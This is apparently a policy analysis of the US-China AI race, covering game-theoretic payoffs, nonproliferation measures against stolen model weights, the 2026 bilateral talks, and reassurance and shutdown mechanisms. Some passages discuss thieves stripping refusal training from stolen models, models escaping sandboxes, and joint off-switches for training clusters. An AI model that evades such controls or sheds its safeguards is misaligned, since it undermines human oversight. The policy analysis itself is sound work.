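Root's game model of the race shows when a common danger would change what states do. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose once between cooperating and sabotaging the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging whether or not the other cooperates, so both sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might bring, and each makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. Perhaps a state that gets far enough ahead no longer has to fear punishment.

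Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only in the final version, which adds shared risks that build up over time.

Invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each state gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both sabotage, while a state that sabotages alone gets 8 and its victim gets 0. Now suppose each state's sabotage also makes it easier for thieves to get a dangerous model, perhaps because its hackers leave a way into the lab, and that this lowers both states' payoffs by an expected d. The table compares a state's payoff from cooperating with its payoff from sabotaging.

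| d | If the rival cooperates | If the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 or 8: sabotage | 0 or 3: sabotage |
| 2.5 | 6 or 5.5: cooperate | −2.5 or −2: sabotage |
| 4 | 6 or 4: cooperate | −4 or −5: cooperate |

When d is between 2 and 3, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so inspections and reassurance can decide whether they cooperate. When d is above 3, each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. With a catastrophe loss of 200, d reaches 3 if one state's sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points.

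The shared risk encourages cooperation only if it depends on what the states do. If terrorists were certain to get the model anyway, both states would lose the same amount in every outcome and would go on sabotaging each other. The risk also gives little reason to cooperate to a state that the thieves would leave alone, because d is close to zero for that state. For the risk to produce cooperation, leaders therefore have to believe both that AI is dangerous and that their own conduct affects how many people get hold of it.

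### What cooperation would require

In the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow three methods from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. "Compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, much as governments track uranium. "Information security" means guarding model weights. "AI security" means building models and services that detect and refuse harmful requests, as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

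Once a thief has a model's weights and has removed its refusals, only compute security restrains them. Rivals would need to add other measures for dealing with a theft, and each measure would require them to reveal something.

| Measure | What a state would reveal | Why its rival might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Where its chips are and who uses them | The records could expose military clusters |
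| Warning of a theft | That thieves got in, and what the model can do | The warning could embarrass it or help other thieves |
| Sharing attribution | Evidence from its spies and hackers | It could lose those sources |
| Taking down hosted copies | A way to recognise the model | A request might target an honest competitor |
| Criminal law | Evidence that will stand up in court | It may find the hackers useful |
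| Rules on releasing weights | Test results for unreleased models | Its own companies might lose more |

A chip can help report its own location by replying to a message from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 600 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding this feature a manageable technical problem. They are less confident about enforcing export controls and confirming that owners have scrapped old chips.

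Even good tracking would leave enough chips unaccounted for that a thief could run a model on a small scale. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If governments tracked ten million such chips and lost track of only one in a thousand, the missing chips could run more than 600 copies.

China also has good reason to distrust chip tracking, because the United States would use the same records to enforce its export controls against it. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location checks for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold in China. Each country could instead keep its own register and tell the other only when chips went missing. That would protect both countries' secrets, but each would have to trust the other's register.

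Warning a rival about a theft would be easier. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw that its most dangerous stolen tool exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix two months before the WannaCry attack. A developer whose model was stolen could similarly use its own copy to look for the flaws that the thief's copy would find. Its government could then tell the rival about those that affected the rival's hospitals and power grid, though the government's own spies might be using some of the same flaws.

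A government may also ignore a rival's warning. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that terrorists were planning to attack large gatherings in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. In 2017, when relations were much less hostile, he had thanked Donald Trump for CIA information that helped to stop an attack in St Petersburg. A warning about a stolen model would probably also come when relations were bad.

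Attribution is easier to share if the recipient can check it. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed this independently, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place. The tip revealed little about how the Soviet Union gathered intelligence, since the United States already knew it had satellites. Evidence about hackers often comes from secret access to their computers, so a government may be willing to share a suspect's internet addresses but not how it got them.

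A cloud company has to recognise a stolen copy before it can take it down. A simple digital fingerprint would identify an exact copy without revealing the weights, but the thief could defeat it by changing a single number. More robust methods would compare the weights approximately or test how the model behaved, which would require the company to look closely at what its customers were running. China might also suspect that an American accusation of theft was meant to shut down a competitor. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

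Takedowns may not last either. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread malware, but it was back by November. The ten-month interruption was still worthwhile, and a similar interruption in the use of a stolen model might give defenders enough time to fix most of the flaws it could find.

Breaking into a lab is already a crime in both the United States and China, so new laws would mainly need to cover people who keep, sell or run a model that somebody else stole. The two countries have no extradition treaty, but each could promise to prosecute offenders at home. They came close to this in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, and China reportedly arrested several hackers whom the Americans had identified. American officials later accused China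 of breaking the two governments' promise, made at the same time, not to steal trade secrets for their companies. Cooperation against criminals may be easier to keep going if it doesn't depend on a promise to stop spying.

### How the nuclear agreements worked

The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 is strong evidence that bitter rivals can work together to keep a weapon from others. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it jointly during the Vietnam War. They could agree only after the Americans dropped plans for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire one and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

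In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection, or found a bomb too expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

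The treaty was also aimed much more at governments than at thieves. It forbids nuclear powers to give weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists, but sets no standard for how well they must guard those weapons. Its inspectors look for missing material by comparing how much a plant has with how much it should have. This could work for chips but not for model weights, because a thief can copy the file without removing the original.

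In April 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan's confession, the United Nations Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, and to guard the materials for making them. The United States removed a reference to intercepting shipments after China objected, which suggests that China will accept duties to police its own territory more readily than a right for others to act.

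Nearly every government has since reported on its laws to a committee of the Council, but many poorer countries lack the officials to enforce them, and the committee can't punish anyone. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them. It also defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority, so a contractor hacking for a ministry might not count. A similar resolution on AI models would help mostly with countries that don't care who rents their servers, and much less with a government that protects its own hackers.

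The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism demanded less of its members. George W. Bush and Putin launched it in 2006, with China among the 13 original partners, and it grew to 89 countries. Members practised detecting smuggled material, tracing where it came from and responding to an attack. Membership was voluntary and didn't require countries to reveal what was in their arsenals. The initiative continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but its work stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because its co-chairs, the United States and Russia, were no longer willing to meet.

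Joint exercises of this kind would be a sensible start for AI. American and Chinese officials could practise responding to an imaginary theft without disclosing a real one, and they would at least learn whom to call. But the end of the Global Initiative suggests that such arrangements can't be relied on in a crisis between the great powers.

### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

Keeping models away from non-state groups was an early aim of the current US-China talks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices for this (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He added that it was vital for America to keep its lead, which he said was why China wanted to talk. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their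 governments (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

In September the United States and China held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving them out was probably wise, since a dispute over chips could have blocked the proposal.

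Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at the White House later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which use almost the same words. In both, the governments promise a channel for "incidents" without saying whether a stolen model would count as one. As late as 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

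Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

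The main result Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. This could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not address gangs with stolen models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that Monday, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and described America's lead as the best defence.

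The governments have therefore built something they could use to warn each other of a theft, but they have announced little about the problem of non-state groups, which Bessent raised in May. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that experts from both countries are also discussing the shared dangers of AI at think tanks and universities. These experts can explore awkward questions, such as what a theft warning should contain, without committing their governments to anything.

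### When anyone can download an equal model

Keeping a stolen copy from terrorists helps only until an equally capable open model is published, and the same is true of destroying one. Suppose the terrorist group's 10% risk in the running example is spread evenly over two years, after which defences catch up. If the open model appears six months after the theft would have happened, keeping the stolen copy from the group avoids only a quarter of the danger, and the gain falls from 17.7 to about 4.4. If the open model takes 18 months to appear, the gain is about 13.3.

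The recent lag for hacking is close to six months, a delay that would help defenders much more against hackers than against a pathogen. If governments think a model could help someone start a pandemic, it makes little sense to guard it closely but let anyone publish an equally capable one.

The United States and China could agree to test models for such abilities before release and withhold any that exceeded an agreed limit. They would have to share enough results to show that they were applying the same standard, though this might reveal how advanced their labs were. China would probably lose more from this rule, because its companies compete abroad by giving models away, whereas the leading American companies sell access to theirs. Hospitals and small software companies that rely on open models for defence would also be worse off.

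China's government has begun to claim more control over what its companies export. In October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance.

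The exemption for published technology is reasonable, since no licence can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The simpler licensing is harder to reconcile with preventing misuse, because an open release is the easiest way for a terrorist to get a model. But officials could use even a simple licence to ask for safety tests, which could give them a chance to stop a release. Washington could offer to require the same tests of American open models, so that the request looks less like an attempt to hold Chinese companies back.

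In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would reward members with market access and government contracts. Governments might use these rewards to get companies to follow common standards. The cartel was designed to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, but a similar group could require members to test models before publishing them and report stolen ones. A developer outside the group could still publish any model, so the group would need to include every company close to the frontier and keep admitting new ones as the cost of building a dangerous model fell.

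## Reassurance, safety help and security help instead of force

A country with a leading AI project can lower the risk of attack by making its rivals less afraid of what it is building. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this through restraint, which they define as choosing not to threaten another country's survival even if AI has made that easy. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses the term more broadly and recommends a foreign policy with fewer military commitments.) Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

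### Making a promise believable

Any government can promise not to dominate others, including one that plans to do so. Patell and Guest therefore look for signals that cost something, and distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** the government pays only if it breaks its word, for example through public disgrace.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at once, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** it pays later, whatever it does.
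- **Reducible costs:** it pays at once but recovers the cost by keeping its word.

Sunk costs can't show that a government is restrained. Suppose that dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 10 in a preventive war. The aggressive government will sacrifice up to 110 to avoid being attacked before its system is ready. The restrained one will sacrifice only up to 10, because it gains only peace. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government is therefore too large for the restrained one. Instalment costs can't show restraint either, for much the same reason.

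Tying hands and reducible costs can work because a government that keeps its promise loses nothing in the end. The penalty for breaking the promise only has to be at least 100 for even an aggressive government to be better off keeping it.

But the penalty must still hurt after AI has changed the balance of power. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and won. Other countries normally punish cheats by refusing to deal with them later, but a dominant state might not need those countries. A sum of money that looks enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

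The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V is the rival's loss if the other side dominates it. With c = 10 and V = 100, the limit is 10%. That assumes an attack always works. If it works 60% of the time, as in the running example, the limit is about 17%. Now suppose that every American presidential election has a 5% chance of bringing in a government that would break the promise. After three elections the chance that one of them has done so is 14%, and after four it is 19%, which is over the limit.

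Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures for the near future. The president could appoint officials known for respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write that respect into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, and tighten the exception that lets a president, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight of its members about a covert operation. Some of these steps could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

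These measures would not convince a determined sceptic, but they may not need to. If nobody expects theft, the state in the running example stops wanting to attack its careful rival once q falls from 0.30 to below about 0.127, even though it can still be quite suspicious.

### Taking the option away

A stronger kind of reassurance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make dominating others impossible instead of just discouraging it. The United States could build AI systems that can't design new superweapons, or that refuse to do so even if the president asks. If its rivals were sure of this, they would have no reason to fear domination.

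Nobody knows how to make a model refuse reliably. The Americans could also undo the refusal training, so China would have to check that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. It would also have to rule out secret data centres. Even a model that did no weapons work might make scientific discoveries that the army could use.

A model with the guarantee might still help build a successor without it. Developers could try to make each generation refuse to work on any such successor. Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making an AI system's goals hard to change, when developers may need to change them to prevent an accident. This way of reassuring rivals about American power could therefore make a loss of control more likely.

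They also discuss three more speculative mechanisms:

- **Escrow:** the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields:** these are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that switch themselves off if they cross a border.
- **Automatic degradation:** a detected American first strike would trigger damage to American assets, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres.

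Patell and Guest find a partial precedent for automatic degradation in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty may therefore depend on other countries to enforce it.

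Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of the three today. An aggressive government might also take its chips back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A president's promise can't restrain an AI system that nobody controls. In the running example, a promise that the rival fully believed would have the same effect as an equal copy of the model. It would reduce q to zero but leave P unchanged, so it would prevent an attack on a careful leader but not on a reckless one. If the rival expected thieves to copy the model, the promise would make little difference, because it would reduce the gain from attacking only from 27.5 to 24.5.

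The shared danger won't fall unless the rival becomes more careful, and other countries can help by sharing safety methods. For instance, Anthropic's finding that models stay in their sandboxes more often if someone explains the rules to them is as useful in Beijing as in San Francisco. A little help might be enough in some cases. Attacking the reckless rival with no lead stops being worthwhile once P falls from 10% to below about 8.3%.

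Sharing safety methods with a reckless leader is riskier, because a method that makes a model do what its operators want also makes it more useful to their army, and a rival that keeps control of its system is better able to dominate others. Suppose safety help halves P to 5% but raises q from 0.30 to 0.35. The gain from attacking then falls only from 30 to 27. Safety training also does little to reduce the danger from theft, because thieves can remove it from a stolen model.

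Incident reports would help other labs avoid the same mistakes, and would show that a developer looks for problems. But a lab that admits to a near-disaster also gives its rivals an argument for attacking it. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, and the United States has long waived some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could have a similar rule that neither government would impose sanctions over an incident the other reported voluntarily.

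Inspectors could check whether a lab had adopted the precautions it promised, though they would have trouble proving that the resulting model was safe.

The two governments could also build joint off-switches for their largest training clusters. They would have to decide whether one government could stop a cluster alone. Suppose each has a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm, independently of the other. If either can use the switch alone, they would stop 99% of real emergencies, but there would be nearly a 10% chance of a needless shutdown each year. If both must agree, the chance of a needless shutdown falls to 0.25%, but they would stop only 81% of real emergencies.

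A government that could shut down its rival's cluster without the rival's consent might also do so to catch up, so the rival would probably insist on joint approval. Holding the chips in escrow in a neutral country might be a compromise, because the host could decide whether there was an emergency. Shutting down the cluster would not stop a copy of the model that had already left it.

### The locks America would not share

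The nearest precedent for giving safety technology to a rival is the debate over permissive action links (PALs), the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code. A PAL mainly defends against thieves and disobedient officers. Patell and Guest note that it restricts who can launch a weapon but doesn't stop the military as a whole from using it.

American officials debated sharing nuclear security techniques with Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests and again after the September 11 attacks. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* account of the dispute. Government scientists generally favoured sharing, and many experts considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break American law and the Nonproliferation Treaty. Others feared that sharing weapon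 locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a concern that had also stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Pakistan's fear that the locks would contain a hidden kill switch was another obstacle.

The United States secretly gave Pakistan simpler equipment instead. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007) asked why the newspaper had kept its knowledge of the programme from readers for so long. Secrecy can make security help easier for a proud government to accept, but it weakens a promise of restraint, because people who don't know about the promise can't shame the government for breaking it.

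It may be possible to share the idea behind a lock without handing over the device. Lewis mentions a 1999 op-ed that called for declassifying basic information about PALs. In the 1970s American scientists helped France with its nuclear weapons through "negative guidance", in which the French described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. An American lab could similarly comment on a Chinese lab's plan for guarding its weights without revealing its own defences. A lab that designed its own locks would also have less reason to fear a hidden switch.

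The American programme to secure Soviet weapons went much further, but Russia badly needed the help. According to NTI's *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Russia was in a deep economic crisis, and some Russians saw the aid as a way to meet their disarmament obligations and prevent uncontrolled proliferation. China today is not in that position. American conditions on the aid, including some about human rights, also caused trouble. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called such demands counterproductive with Russia and warned against repeating the mistake with Pakistan, after some members of Congress wanted access to A. Q. Khan in return for assistance.

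In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July. If the two governments can't keep talking about guarding uranium, they will find it hard to start helping each other guard AI models, which are newer and more secret.

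### What happens when the lock works

Suppose the state in the running example overcomes these obstacles and helps its rival protect the model, which cuts the chance of theft from 100% to 30%. For simplicity, assume that either all three thieves get a copy or none does. If all three do, P is 20.4% and q is 0.05, and if none does, P is 2% and q is 0.30. The table gives the state's expected losses.

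| | Theft certain | 30% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shared loss | 40.8 | 15.0 |
| Expected relative-power loss | 5 | 22.5 |
| Total | 45.8 | 37.5 |
| Gain from striking | 27.5 | 22.5 |

The help is worthwhile because it lowers the total loss by 8.3. But it also means the rival will probably keep its lead, so the state has much more to fear from the rival's power. The gain from striking remains more than twice the cost of 10, so a state could spend years making its rival's lab secure and still want to bomb it.

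If theft is certain, the gain from an attack is still 24.5 even when the state fully believes the promise. If the state also gives security help, the gain falls to 9.0 and an attack is no longer worthwhile. Preventing an attack therefore takes both security help and reassurance about power.

With a 30% chance of theft, the reassurance must be almost perfect, because q has to fall from 22.5% to about 1.6%. Security help makes this easier. If it cut the chance of theft to 10%, the expected shared loss would be 7.7 and q could be as high as 9%. The promise would then have to reduce the state's fear of domination by 60%, instead of more than 90%.

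The order also matters, because a state that relies on its spies will not want to lock them out until it believes the promise, and the rival won't let foreign engineers into its lab until it believes they aren't spies. The two sides could start with protection against criminals, which would leave the state's own spies with access for now. The rival could also offer the state an account for using the model, which would give the state some of what it might have stolen without increasing the number of holders. If the account kept q at 0.05, the gain from striking would fall to 12.0, although the state would have to trust the rival not to close the account in a crisis.

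### Promises, resilience and threats

Mazarr's proposed pledge against attacks on AI projects would mainly reassure the leader, whose project is the more likely target, while Patell and Guest's promise would reassure the follower. Together they could form a bargain in which the follower promises not to attack in return for the leader's promise not to dominate. Mazarr also wants the United States to invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind and to watch China's progress closely, so that it doesn't have to depend on Chinese goodwill.

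Supporters of sabotage threats reply that promises without enforcement will not hold. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. Mazarr agrees that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises could be a basis for further measures.

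The reply is right about bare promises, which would not prevent the mutual sabotage in Root's simplest model. It is less convincing against a promise backed by something the other side can seize or switch off. If AI did make one country invincible, neither collateral nor the threat of sabotage would restrain it afterwards, so the choice between them matters only before then, while a broken promise can still be punished. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect does not depend on trust, but it brings a risk of war that an agreed penalty largely avoids.

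The approach leaders choose may depend on their priorities. Smith and colleagues describe another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, in which players considered how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were more inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress. Sharing safety methods would do little to reassure such people, who would first want to know how long China's lead would last.

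Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on trust. It aims to make sure the United States can survive whatever happens, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Part of the strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient, which lowers f, the chance that an attack works. If theft is certain and f falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the gain from striking falls from 27.5 to 9.2. This gives the attacker less reason to strike but doesn't make it any safer, since its expected loss if it doesn't strike is still 45.8.

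The other part is to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which lowers R, the loss from being behind. A frightened state could do this for itself, and could also prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks, which would lower S. With a 30% chance of theft, cutting both losses by 60% would reduce the gain from striking to 9.0, even if the state believed nothing its rival said. But that is a lot of protection to build, and the rival might suspect that a well-defended state was preparing to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly because of this problem.

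AI Futures' *AI 2040* combines reassurance with a threat. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately keep their computing power vulnerable to destruction by other countries. Public research would largely remove the fear that one country will pull ahead, but it would also help more people build dangerous systems. The plan therefore depends heavily on the delay and on the threat to destroy chips.

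Any agreement that goes beyond promises needs verification and enforcement tools that mostly don't exist yet. A RAND strategy summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) recommends starting now to build the technology to verify agreements, while it is still unclear which agreements the United States will want. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on AI systems might take several years to develop. Governments that wait for a crisis before starting would have to rely mostly on each other's promises.
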